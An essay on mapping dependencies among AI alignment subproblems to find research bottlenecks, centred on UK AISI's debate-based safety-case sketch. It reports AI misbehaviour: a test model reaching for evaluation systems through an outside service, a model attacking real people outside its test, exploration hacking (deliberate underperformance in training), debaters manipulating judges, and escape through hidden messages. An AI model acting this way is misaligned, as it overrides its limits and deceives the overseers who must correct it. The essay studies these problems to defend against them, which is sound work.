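# Finding bottlenecks in AI alignment research with dependency maps

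## Alignment subproblems, dependencies and bottlenecks

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers divide the field into subproblems that people can state and work on separately, but some need results from others. A dependency map records those needs in a drawing or a table. Planners and engineers have used such maps for about fifty years to organize large projects. In May 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed mapping the dependencies within alignment research so that separate groups could coordinate their work. The hope is that a map will show which few problems hold up the rest.

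UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* distinguishes stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them (what researchers call AI control) from designing systems that do not attempt such actions (alignment in the strict sense). Surveys tend to cover both. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of some 800 links, groups control, value alignment and instruction-following together as technical work to keep future systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world".

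### Three of the subproblems

Specifying a goal means stating what a system should do precisely enough that any system satisfying the statement also does what people wanted. Training usually rewards something measurable, such as passing tests or pleasing a rater, that seldom matches the intention exactly. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes a pessimistic possibility in which capable systems find and exploit any gap between the two. Smaller versions of this already happen. During a cyber-security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, UK AISI found a model running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

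Verifying internals means establishing what a model is computing or aiming at from its internal workings. A modern model's aims come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than from code that someone wrote line by line. A person who looks at those numbers learns almost nothing from them directly. Asking the model is a poor substitute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people outside its assigned test, and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

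Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding the right behavior when people cannot efficiently judge it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. If the judges reward code that merely looks right, training will produce more of it. The proposed remedies try to reduce a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI model might assist the judge, or two models might argue opposite sides while the judge decides who won. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, an April 2025 talk about UK AISI's alignment work, Pfau called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight even when the model is not pretending to be aligned.

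### How a solution to one can need a result from another

The debate method shows how two of these subproblems connect. UK AISI wants to train models through a debate game in which giving honest and accurate answers is the winning strategy. Theorists can try to prove that the game has this property. Such a proof applies to the game's equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy, so someone also has to show that training reaches that equilibrium.

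Training might not reach the equilibrium, in which case the proof would not apply to the resulting model. One possible cause is exploration hacking, where a model avoids certain behavior in training so that it won't be reinforced. This can work because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. Exploration hacking is hard to notice from the outside, because a debater that holds back its best move can look just like one that has no better move.

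UK AISI therefore expects that ruling out exploration hacking "likely requires some whitebox understanding", meaning some knowledge of the model's internal workings. So scalable oversight, at least through debate, needs a result from research on verifying internals.

The word "likely" matters, though, because UK AISI names learning theory, the mathematics of what a training process converges to, as another possible way to get the same assurance. It also doubts whether the most popular way of reading internals will scale to advanced models. Even good knowledge of internals would not be enough, because the debate method has a difficulty of its own. A dishonest debater may be able to quickly build an argument whose flaw an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to expose.

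Problem A *needs* problem B, or has a dependency on B, if a usable solution to A requires a result from B. The word "usable" matters because work on A can often start long before B is solved. For example, UK AISI wants people who design oversight methods to work in parallel with the search for situations in which a model would behave badly, on the assumption that this search problem will be solved. Their designs still can't be used until it is.

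There is also a difference between results that a subproblem needs and results that would only help. For example, debate currently targets correct answers, and UK AISI suggests that a formal definition of honesty could relax some of the conditions debate has to meet. If debate could work without that definition, then the definition is not a dependency.

### The same map as a graph and as a matrix

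A dependency map consists of subproblems and the dependencies, or links, between them. An example map could contain the three subproblems above, labelled G (specifying goals), V (verifying internals) and O (scalable oversight). In this map, O needs V for the reason just given. For illustration only, we also assume that O needs G, since a judge would need some standard for what to reward, and that G and V don't need each other.

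Drawn as a graph, the map has three points and two arrows, one from O to V and one from O to G. Each arrow runs from the problem that has the need to the problem that can meet it. Written as a matrix, the map lists the same three problems down the side and across the top:

| | G | V | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** Specifying goals | · | | |
| **V** Verifying internals | | · | |
| **O** Scalable oversight | X | X | · |

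From here on, a mark in a row means that the row's problem needs the column's problem. Row O has marks under G and V, so scalable oversight needs both. The marks in a problem's column show which problems need it. Column V has one mark, in row O, so only scalable oversight needs V. Rows G and V have no marks because those problems need nothing else on the map. The dots on the diagonal only show where a problem's row crosses its own column.

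The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if problem *i* needs problem *j* and 0 otherwise. Each arrow in the graph corresponds to a 1 in the matrix, so anyone with one form can rebuild the other. With *n* problems there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links, which makes 6 for three problems, 56 for eight and 9,900 for a hundred.

Engineers use two opposite conventions for reading these tables. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, list what a task needs in its row, as does the *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial*. *Introduction to DSM* lists it in the column and notes that the literature contains many examples of both. The two versions carry the same information, since each is the other flipped across the diagonal. But a reader who applied the wrong convention to the table above would conclude that goals and internals must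 both wait for oversight, when the table shows that oversight must wait for them.

Two problems on a map can be independent, dependent in one direction, or dependent on each other. Eppinger and colleagues illustrate these relations with pairs of design tasks, and call mutually dependent tasks coupled. G and V are independent, so separate teams can finish them in any order. O depends on V, so V has to be solved first. V and O would become coupled if tools for reading a model's internals produced far more findings than people could check. V would then depend on O as well, a mark would appear in row V under O, and neither problem could reach a usable solution before the other.

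### Bottlenecks and what people mistake for them

A bottleneck is the subproblem on which extra progress would most advance alignment research as a whole. People often confuse being a bottleneck with being important, being difficult, or coming early in the order of work.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose G takes two years and V takes five, the two can proceed in parallel, and turning both results into a working oversight method takes three more years. The whole project then takes eight years. Cutting a year from G doesn't shorten the project, because the final stage still can't start until V is done. Cutting a year from either V or the final stage shortens it to seven. Of those two, the bottleneck is the one where extra effort would save more time, which a map of links alone can't show. If extra researchers could save a year on V but only a month on the final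 stage, V is the bottleneck.

G comes early because its row is empty, meaning nothing has to precede it, but hurrying it gains nothing. Scalable oversight is arguably the most important of the three, because it is the result people want to use, but it can't be solved before V. It is also easy to misjudge a problem's importance by how much has been written about it. UK AISI says that longer entries in its list of research areas mostly reflect where its staff and collaborators have worked.

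Difficulty can also mislead, because even a very hard problem is not a bottleneck if nothing else depends on solving it. Translating everything that a neural network computes into terms a person can follow would be extraordinarily hard, but UK AISI tries to define narrower tasks for interpretability researchers so that its safety argument does not need the full translation. A fairly easy problem that everybody has neglected may hold up a great deal of other work.

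Bottlenecks also move. If enough people joined the work on V to shorten it to less than two years, G would become the slower of the two and would determine the completion date.

A subproblem is load-bearing if every route on the map to the overall goal requires solving it. In the example, all three subproblems are load-bearing, including G, which is not the bottleneck. If learning theory turned out to be a second way to rule out exploration hacking, V would no longer be load-bearing. V could still be the bottleneck if learning theory looked slower and extra work on V would speed up the project more than extra work anywhere else.

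### Where the two mapping methods come from

The pattern of dependencies among three problems is easy to see, but finding it among thirty requires a method. Two such methods come from engineering and planning.

John Warfield, an American systems scientist, developed interpretive structural modeling (ISM) at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Columbus, Ohio, to fix problems with a planning scheme Battelle had introduced in 1971. The scheme put every factor relevant to a program into one large array of linked matrices. According to *A Handbook of Interactive Management* (Warfield and Cárdenas, 2002), the marks in the matrices stood for "interaction", which was too vague for many purposes, and people could not see the patterns among so many cells. The scheme also had no procedure for filling in the matrices or keeping the entries consistent with one another. The handbook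 dates Warfield's work on ISM to 1972–74, and he published it in 1974. *Annotated Mathematical Bibliography for Interpretive Structural Modeling* (Warfield, 1992) dates the work slightly earlier, to 1971–73. The earlier start fits the date that George Mason University's *John Warfield Exhibit* gives for the first ISM session, which dealt with urban planning in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in 1973.

In ISM, a group of people judges whether one item bears a stated relation to another, and a computer records the answers and works out a layered graph. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and Warfield (1974), in the preface to *Structuring Complex Systems*, regarded the bookkeeping as a main reason why people rarely did such work thoroughly. He also warned there that people may mistake the finished structure for the achievement, when most of its value depends on what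 they do afterwards. This warning applies to any map of alignment research.

The design structure matrix (DSM) is a square table of tasks like the one above, along with techniques for reordering it. Donald Steward developed it from work in nuclear engineering. *DSM − Where It's Been − Where It Needs to Go* (Steward, 2007) traces it to the 1960s, to a way to raise the output of a nuclear plant and a colleague's method of diagramming equations, which Steward set out to generalize. An internal General Electric report followed in 1968 and a doctoral thesis in 1973. Three journals rejected the idea before it appeared in print in 1981.

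In *The design structure system*, Steward (1981) focused on circuits, in which tasks depend on each other in a loop. He argued that designers constantly encounter circuits because they have to set variables that depend on each other, and that standard planning techniques such as the critical path do not handle them. The eight-year sum above is a small critical-path calculation. It would fail if V also needed O, because neither finishing date could be calculated without the other. Someone would have to start with an estimate and correct it later.

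People disagree about whether graphs or matrices are easier to read. Warfield moved from matrices to graphs because the pattern was hard to see in the matrices. Tyson Browning, a specialist in operations management, wrote in Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix* that a graph with many elements starts to resemble a plate of spaghetti and meatballs, while the matrix stays legible. Both are probably right, since a graph is better for following a chain of dependencies and a matrix is better for looking up a particular pair in a large set.

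### Mapping a field that is still taking shape

It is unclear whether a dependency map can find the bottlenecks in alignment, because researchers are still formulating the field's problems. Eppinger and colleagues observe that most product development redesigns something that already exists. When they studied a car component at General Motors, they could start from the company's records of how it did the work. Alignment researchers have no earlier finished version to consult. UK AISI acknowledges that many of the problems on its own list "are not concrete enough to work on yet", and Arb Research acknowledges that its survey mostly captures problems that someone could already write a paper about. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* treats even the basic character of the alignment problem as uncertain.

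The map might also turn out nearly empty. UK AISI believes that most of the questions its debate work has raised are modular, so researchers can make progress on each without waiting for the others. If that held across the whole field, there would be few links to record and little for either method to analyze. But UK AISI also writes that the interdependencies between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, so a nearly empty map may only mean that nobody has found the links.

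## Choosing the list of subproblems

Researchers have to choose which problems to include in the map before they can look for links between them. That choice can determine which problem the map shows as the bottleneck.

### What omissions and splits do to the result

In the earlier eight-year example, specifying goals (G) took two years, verifying internals (V) took five, and the final work on oversight (O) took three. Suppose O also requires showing that training reaches the equilibrium of the debate game, which takes seven years, but the list left this problem out. The project then takes ten years. Anyone who followed the map would still put extra people on V, but finishing V a year sooner would not shorten the project. They couldn't find the mistake from the map, because it has no row for the problem causing the delay.

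How a list divides its problems also matters, because a simple way to look for bottlenecks is to count how many other problems need each one. Suppose we add two problems to the map, writing rules for a model's behavior (R) and testing whether the model follows them (T), and both need G. O needs both G and V, so three problems now need G and only one needs V, which makes G look like the more likely bottleneck.

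Suppose a second person draws the same map but divides O into five parts. All five need V, and one of them also needs G.

| | Problems that need it, with O as one item | Problems that need it, with O as five items |
|---|---|---|
| **G** Specifying goals | 3 (O, R, T) | 3 (one part of O, R, T) |
| **V** Verifying internals | 1 (O) | 5 (every part of O) |

V now has a higher count than G. The second person did learn that most of O doesn't need G. But V's count rose from one to five only because O was split into five parts. If all five parts had needed G as well, G's count would have risen from three to seven.

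Counts in the other direction also grow. A further problem that needed all of O would depend, directly or indirectly, on three problems on the first map and seven on the second. Filling in the map also takes more work, because the number of possible links rises from 20 to 72.

Merging problems causes different errors. If a list combines O and V into one item called "oversight", the link between them disappears. Merging can also create a false loop. Suppose problem A1 needs B, and B needs A2. A team can solve A2, then B, then A1. If the list merges A1 and A2 into A, then A needs B and B needs A, so the two look coupled and neither seems able to come first.

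### Listing what researchers already work on

The easiest way to get a list is to copy the field's existing divisions. Arb Research sorted its 2025 survey into about 70 research agendas, each covering several papers and often several organizations. An agenda can be defined by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Automated clustering gave poor results, and the team split and merged many agendas by hand.

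A list of this kind shows who is working on each item and roughly how many of them there are. The items are uneven in size. Arb estimates that 10 to 20 full-time staff test whether models can copy themselves to other computers, while more than 500 work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimizing their outputs. The divisions also change over time. Arb calls its taxonomy specific to the year, and changed the top-level split from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" methods. A map with these rows would have changed within a year even if no dependency had changed.

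A bigger difficulty is that most agendas are approaches to problems, not problems themselves. Arb tags many agendas with the problems they might help solve. Three of them share a tag for the danger that a confined AI escapes through hidden messages or targeted phishing: removing dangerous capabilities from models, testing for self-copying, and attacking models to find their weaknesses. Another problem might need protection against such an escape without needing any particular one of these agendas. If the rows are agendas, a person filling in the matrix then has to mark all three or choose one arbitrarily.

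Problems that nobody works on are missing from Arb's survey. Arb used only public information and kept about 700 of the more than 2,000 links it first collected. The survey also has some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the survey, pointed out that three of the studio's outputs appeared under invented titles, although the links led to real work.

The survey contains better material for a map than the names of the agendas. For iterative alignment, Arb lists the assumptions the approach depends on, including that models can't easily deceive people without practice. Each assumption is a candidate subproblem, because someone would have to show that it holds.

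### Listing hazards

Another approach is to start with what could go wrong. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes eight hazards from advanced AI, such as weaponization, deception and power-seeking, and matches them to twelve research problems. For example, it proposes countering deception with honest AI, anomaly detection, cooperative AI and work on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a model shows only in particular situations. The list is now mainly of historical interest and has no entry for scalable oversight.

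Starting from hazards makes it easy to see which ones have few research problems addressing them. Power-seeking, for example, has only two. This approach also shows which research would help against several hazards. Anomaly detection and cooperative AI each appear under four of the eight.

These matches mean that progress on a research problem would make a hazard less likely or less severe, but they aren't dependencies. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that none of the work they propose against weaponization would decisively solve it, so there is no finished result that solving another problem could depend on.

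The paper does contain dependencies, but they are in its descriptions of the research problems. For example, developers might one day train an AI system to get high scores from a second system that stands in for human values, and the first system can exploit any weaknesses in the second. Work on teaching AI systems human values therefore depends on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberate attempts to cause errors. The list of hazards shows these two research problems only as separate remedies for badly specified goals.

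Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against tracing failures back to a single root cause. Accidents in complex systems usually have many interacting causes, including competitive pressure, a weak safety culture and a safety team with too few resources. A map of technical subproblems leaves these out. That seems a fair objection to treating such a map as a complete plan for AI safety, though researchers might still use it to put the technical work in a sensible order.

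### Listing the stages of a proposed system

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) follows information through an imagined AI system and treats each of five stages as a subproblem. The system collects data, infers the state of the world, scores how desirable that state is to people, turns the score into a reward, and chooses actions that earn the reward.

If the subproblems are the stages of a design, some dependencies are obvious, because each stage uses the output of the one before it. Hoang hoped that the stages would be "sufficiently independent to be tackled separately". He also expected that covering a whole design would miss fewer problems than working through the safety problems people had already noticed.

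The details of the roadmap make the first hope look doubtful. The part of the system that acts could earn more reward by corrupting the earlier stages, for example by feeding them false data that makes the world look ideal. The reward therefore has to encourage it to keep the data, inferences and scores reliable. To set such a reward, the fourth stage needs uncertainty estimates from the earlier ones. Reliable data and a good reward thus depend on each other, so at least some of the five stages are coupled rather than linked in a one-way chain.

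A list of stages also hides whatever the design takes for granted. Hoang assumes that the acting system tries to maximize its reward, so no stage covers making sure that it does. (Deriving the list from an argument that a finished system is safe can help here, because the argument has to state its assumptions.)

The stages may not exist as separate parts. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how single networks that learn the whole task replaced language software that passed text through a series of separate modules. Engineers may not be able to find one part of such a network that scores desirability, let alone finish it and hand it to the next team.

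### The dispute over inner and outer alignment

Hoang's roadmap omits inner alignment, the problem of producing a model that pursues its training objective. Outer alignment is the problem of finding an objective that would be good for a model to pursue. Many researchers have treated these as the two main parts of alignment. Together they seem to cover the whole problem, because a model should have the right goals if its training objective is right and it pursues that objective.

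Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that dividing alignment into inner and outer alignment makes it harder than it needs to be. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce (outer alignment), and they train a model to care only about the grader's estimate (inner alignment). If the training works perfectly, the model cares about high estimates, not diamonds. It will prefer a plan that fools the grader to one that produces diamonds, and a very capable model will search for such plans. Success at inner alignment therefore makes outer alignment harder, because the grader has to withstand that search. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind can be fooled, partly because the number of possible plans is so large.

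Turner thinks neither half is necessary. Training shapes a model the way a chisel shapes stone, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. So a reward that describes the developers' wishes badly might still produce a model that cares about diamonds directly. Turner's main evidence is that people acquire human values without taking any precise grading procedure as their goal. Turner also points out that nobody knows how to write a safe objective even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. If simple tasks fail as badly as complicated ones, the difficulty may come from the grading rather than the complexity of human values.

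The human example is suggestive, but it doesn't show how developers could get the same result in an AI. If a training objective only loosely determines the goals a model ends up with, developers might have less control than the two-part plan implied. Alignment could then be harder even if Turner is right about how training works.

Developers also need reasonably good grading whichever plan they follow. An AI that learns in the real world keeps meeting situations its developers didn't prepare for. If it hides a diamond from the grader and receives the wrong reward, training may push its aims in the wrong direction. Turner can answer that the grading only has to be right in the situations that come up during training, not against every trick a superintelligent system could invent. This requirement is much weaker, but it still resembles part of outer alignment.

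Some of the disagreement is about how widely the criticism applies. Turner quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who mostly uses the two terms for one strategy and doubts that people can sort the parts of a system into "outer" and "inner". Turner limits the criticism to plans that make a model pursue a grader's output, and accepts that the terms have other uses.

The plan a map is based on strongly affects which subproblems look necessary. If every route on the map runs through outer and inner alignment, both will look necessary, but that follows from the list of subproblems, and the map can't test it. If Turner is right, a model could end up with good aims without anyone solving either problem, and the map couldn't show this.

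The labels have also changed meaning. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, once defined outer alignment as finding a desirable objective, which is close to G. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes it as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are", which is close to O. Two people could therefore seem to disagree about whether outer alignment needs V when they are only using different definitions of the term.

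### One field with several end points

People also disagree about what the subproblems should achieve. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called "AI alignment". Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want, such as following instructions. Social judiciousness means that the system doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends in the settings where people use it. Takeover avoidance means that a very capable future system doesn't steer the world toward outcomes that people don't want.

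Work toward one ideal can set back another. Reducing a model's false statements helps with social judiciousness, because the model spreads less misinformation. But it might also give the model a better understanding of its own situation, which would help a misaligned model deceive the people overseeing it. Similarly, if developers train a model to keep anything that looks bad out of its written reasoning, the model seems more reliable but may have learned to hide its intentions.

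Jha and colleagues agree that some projects serve more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. They argue from concepts and examples, which make a good case that conflicts can happen but don't show how common they are. They leave it to future research to measure how often reducing false statements makes models better at scheming.

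If conflicts are common, alignment needs several maps with different end points. A dependency map can't show that progress in one place causes harm in another, so one combined map would hide the conflicts. Separate maps could at least show which subproblems the ideals share. Before funding a shared subproblem, someone would still have to check that the version of it that helps one ideal doesn't harm another.

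Whoever defines the end point also has to state how many systems it covers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm together, for instance through competition or feedback between them and human institutions. If the end point is a safe society, a list of problems about single models is incomplete, and solving them all might not be enough.

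### Why scores for each problem can't show dependencies

Funders and researchers often compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave each of their twelve problems a rough score from one to three on each scale. Importance is how much risk substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how underexplored the problem is, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. Four of the twelve rows are enough to show the difficulty:

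| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Hendrycks and Mazeika don't combine the scores, but multiplying them is a common way to get a ranking. Honest AI then gets 18, tied for the highest of the twelve, and transparency, which is roughly V, gets 3, the lowest. A funder who followed this ranking would support honest AI and not transparency. Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers might find out what a model treats as true by analyzing its internal representations. If no other method works, honest AI can't succeed without progress on transparency.

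More careful scoring wouldn't fix this, because each score describes one problem and a dependency is a relation between two. Twelve problems with three scores each give 36 scores, but there are 132 possible links between the problems, counting each direction separately. Someone could reverse a link on the map without changing any of the scores.

If scorers account for dependencies by giving transparency extra importance because honest AI needs it, they count the benefits of honest AI twice, once in each row. Tractability scores also depend on when people give them, because a problem that depends on another may look hopeless today and easy once the other is solved. A survey that asks experts to rate research areas one at a time has the same limits, however many experts answer.

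The scores are still useful alongside a map, because tractability roughly measures how much extra effort would speed up each problem, which the links don't show.

### Four tests for a usable list

Each item should contain one idea. "Honest AI" in the 2022 list contains two: finding out what a model holds to be true, and getting the model to say only that. The first might need transparency even if the second doesn't, so a single yes or no to "does honest AI need transparency?" would be misleading. If people answer differently because they are thinking of different halves of an item, they should split it.

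Each subproblem also needs a condition for counting as solved, because a link means that one problem needs a result from another. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith calls the usual standard for alignment as a whole "quite hazy", and many subproblems are no clearer. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a partial condition for transparency, which would succeed if people could predict a model's behavior in various situations without testing it. A map would also need to specify which situations and how accurate the predictions must be.

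The condition should be possible to meet. Großmann cites proofs that, for sufficiently general kinds of AI system, no procedure can always decide whether a system satisfies a given alignment property on every possible input. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that narrower problems may be solvable. For V, "finds a deliberately planted goal in nine out of ten test models" is a usable condition, while "proves that a model will never cause harm" probably isn't. People should also agree on the condition before the work starts, or they will be tempted to adjust it to fit the results.

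The subproblems should be similar in size. In the list that Leech and colleagues review, aligning AI systems' goals with human goals is one problem out of ten, alongside economic disruption and governance, whereas Arb lists about 70 agendas for technical safety alone. Either level of detail can work, but mixing them brings back the counting problem. Research problems have no standard unit of size, and Arb's estimates of staff numbers measure how much attention a problem gets more than how difficult it is.

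Weighting the items is a partial remedy. If each fifth of O counts as 0.2 of a problem, V's count in the earlier example returns to 1, and G's becomes 2.2. The weights are guesses too, so it's worth splitting or merging the doubtful items to see whether the same problem still comes out on top. Mapmakers may also have to shorten the list to keep the number of comparisons manageable, as a workshop at the carmaker Ford did when it selected 26 of 127 problems.

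Finally, the list needs a stated end point. The ten hard problems came from imagining that AI had turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050 and asking what people must have solved to get there. Carlsmith used to think of solving alignment as learning to build AI systems that people would happily trust with almost unlimited power. He now thinks this is the wrong standard and considers the goal of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Building AI that people would trust with that much power would probably require a very accurate account of what they want, while avoiding a takeover might require only a rough one. A demanding version of G could therefore be necessary on a map for the first goal but not on a map for the second.

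## Deriving subproblems from a safety argument

Researchers can also find subproblems by working backwards. They write out the argument that a finished AI system is safe, as if they already had it, and look for steps nobody can yet support. Each unsupported step is a candidate subproblem, and the argument's conclusion is the end point of the list. UK AISI's alignment team adopted this method in its May 2025 research agenda, which is probably the closest the field has come to a working dependency map.

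### Why UK AISI wanted a map

Work in one area of alignment is often of little use without work in another. A theoretical method for overseeing AI systems is no use until someone can run it efficiently, and experiments on current models may not be enough to show that a method will work on future ones. As UK AISI puts it, "the most useful research depends on what others are doing". Because these connections are hard to see, researchers can't easily tell which problem most needs solving next. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more to alignment as a whole.

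UK AISI gives no figures for this neglect, so its claim is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The uneven staffing in Arb Research's survey is consistent with the claim, but a small team doesn't prove that its problem deserves more people.

The proposed remedy borrows from industries that must show their products are safe. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for AI systems far more capable than today's. UK AISI therefore writes sketches, which assume that some future research succeeds and mark where the argument relies on it. It prefers detailed sketches, even if some details are guesses, because readers can find holes in them more easily than in general ones.

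The team then tries to restate each hole as a well-defined problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A specialist who has never worked on alignment could work on that problem without first learning the rest of the argument.

### How a gap in an argument becomes a subproblem

The first detailed sketch for alignment, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), came out the same month. It uses a standard notation in which every claim either divides into subclaims or rests directly on evidence, such as a proof or an experiment. Its diagram also shows defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. A gap appears as an empty evidence box or a defeater that nobody has answered.

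The result is a dependency map whose links come from the logic of the argument. If a claim is true only when three subclaims are all true, then anyone relying on the claim needs all three. The notation also helps prevent omissions, because where the subclaims don't logically guarantee the claim, whoever writes the argument must add and support a separate claim that nothing important is missing. Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting one such claim by having people try hard to find further problems.

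The links in a safety argument show which subclaims a conclusion needs, but not the order in which to research them. Work on one subclaim may depend on results from work on another, and someone has to look for those dependencies separately.

### What the debate sketch tries to establish

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, doing work that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. The main danger Buhl and colleagues examine is sabotage, such as faking results.

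To prevent sabotage, the developers train the agent through debate. One copy of the model answers a question and defends the answer by breaking it into smaller claims, while another copy looks for mistakes. The two copies follow one disputed claim at a time until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large piece of code that narrows to which version of a library is running on a server. The judge can check that without understanding the code. The verdict determines the copies' rewards.

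The argument for safety has four main claims, and the open problems fit under them as follows:

```
The agent will not cause unacceptable harm
|
+-- Training has taught the model to play the debate game well
|     +-- The debaters are not holding back
|           open problem: EXPLORATION HACKING
|
+-- The game rewards correct answers
|     +-- A short debate gives the same verdict as a complete one
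|     |     open problem: OBFUSCATED ARGUMENTS
|     +-- Small errors in the subclaims do not change the verdict
|     |     open problem: STABILITY
|     +-- The judges are usually right
|           open problem: SYSTEMATIC HUMAN ERROR
|
+-- The model's behavior stays similar in deployment
|     open problem: DISTRIBUTION SHIFT
|
+-- Occasional errors are tolerable
      open problem: HIGH-STAKES USE
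```

Each item depends on everything directly below it. This argument therefore requires solving all six open problems, although some have more than one possible solution.

The top claim is narrower than "AI is aligned". The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, so the problem of specifying what people want hardly appears. UK AISI also focused on honesty partly because it considers honesty more tractable than other aspects of alignment. That is a sensible place to begin, but it means tractability influenced the map before anyone drew a link.

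### Exploration hacking

To show that the model has learned the game, developers would first need to show that good play is possible with realistic computing power. They would then need to show that training has stopped improving the debaters, and that it stopped because the debaters were playing close to their best. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers can see when improvement stops. Showing why it stopped is harder, because a halt caused by exploration hacking would look the same.

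The safety argument therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back. Another is to have a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, to estimate roughly how much reward was available. An advantage of using an exploration guarantee is that researchers only have to measure missed reward, rather than define or detect scheming.

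In 2025, Buhl and colleagues called the lack of robust guarantees a major gap, and it was still open in late 2026. Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported in September 2026 that exploration hacking could be a significant problem in debate, especially with weak judges and long debates, though they tested only small models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a debate protocol with carefully designed rewards and found that the models didn't reliably learn the behavior the theory predicts. This counts against the claim that training teaches the game, but exploration hacking need not be the cause, because the game may simply have been hard for the models to learn.

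### Obfuscated arguments and stability

A debate follows only one path through an argument, but its verdict is meant to match what a judge would decide after hearing every possible argument and reply. An obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time, can make the two verdicts differ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take far too long. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges, and claim that each contains no factor. One of those ten claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. It has to challenge one, and will probably choose a true one and lose.

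The new protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. The prover breaks the argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably find a large error in these estimates and gains very little.

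Under this protocol, an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its steps a little, so honest provers need arguments that survive small doubts. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*. A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority found. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a *ρ* of 4 for this case. By the same definition, a chain of 20 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 20, because 20 separate 1% risks can add up to 20%.

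They prove that an honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, that is 1/256 for a *ρ* of 4 and 1/160,000 for a *ρ* of 20. The second guarantee might be too small to affect training. They also prove that a dishonest prover can't win on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. If every argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects the answer, which is safe but not useful.

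So the theorem replaces the problem of obfuscated arguments with a question about stability, namely whether the arguments people care about have small values of *ρ*. UK AISI lists experiments on stability among its open questions. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects the error. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

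### Systematic errors by the judge

A judge's random mistakes do little harm because they average out over training. But if a judge is reliably wrong about some topic, or a debater can reliably manipulate the judge, training will reward the model for exploiting the error. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. An AI model would stand in for the human judges during most of the training, so developers would also have to show that it imitates them accurately.

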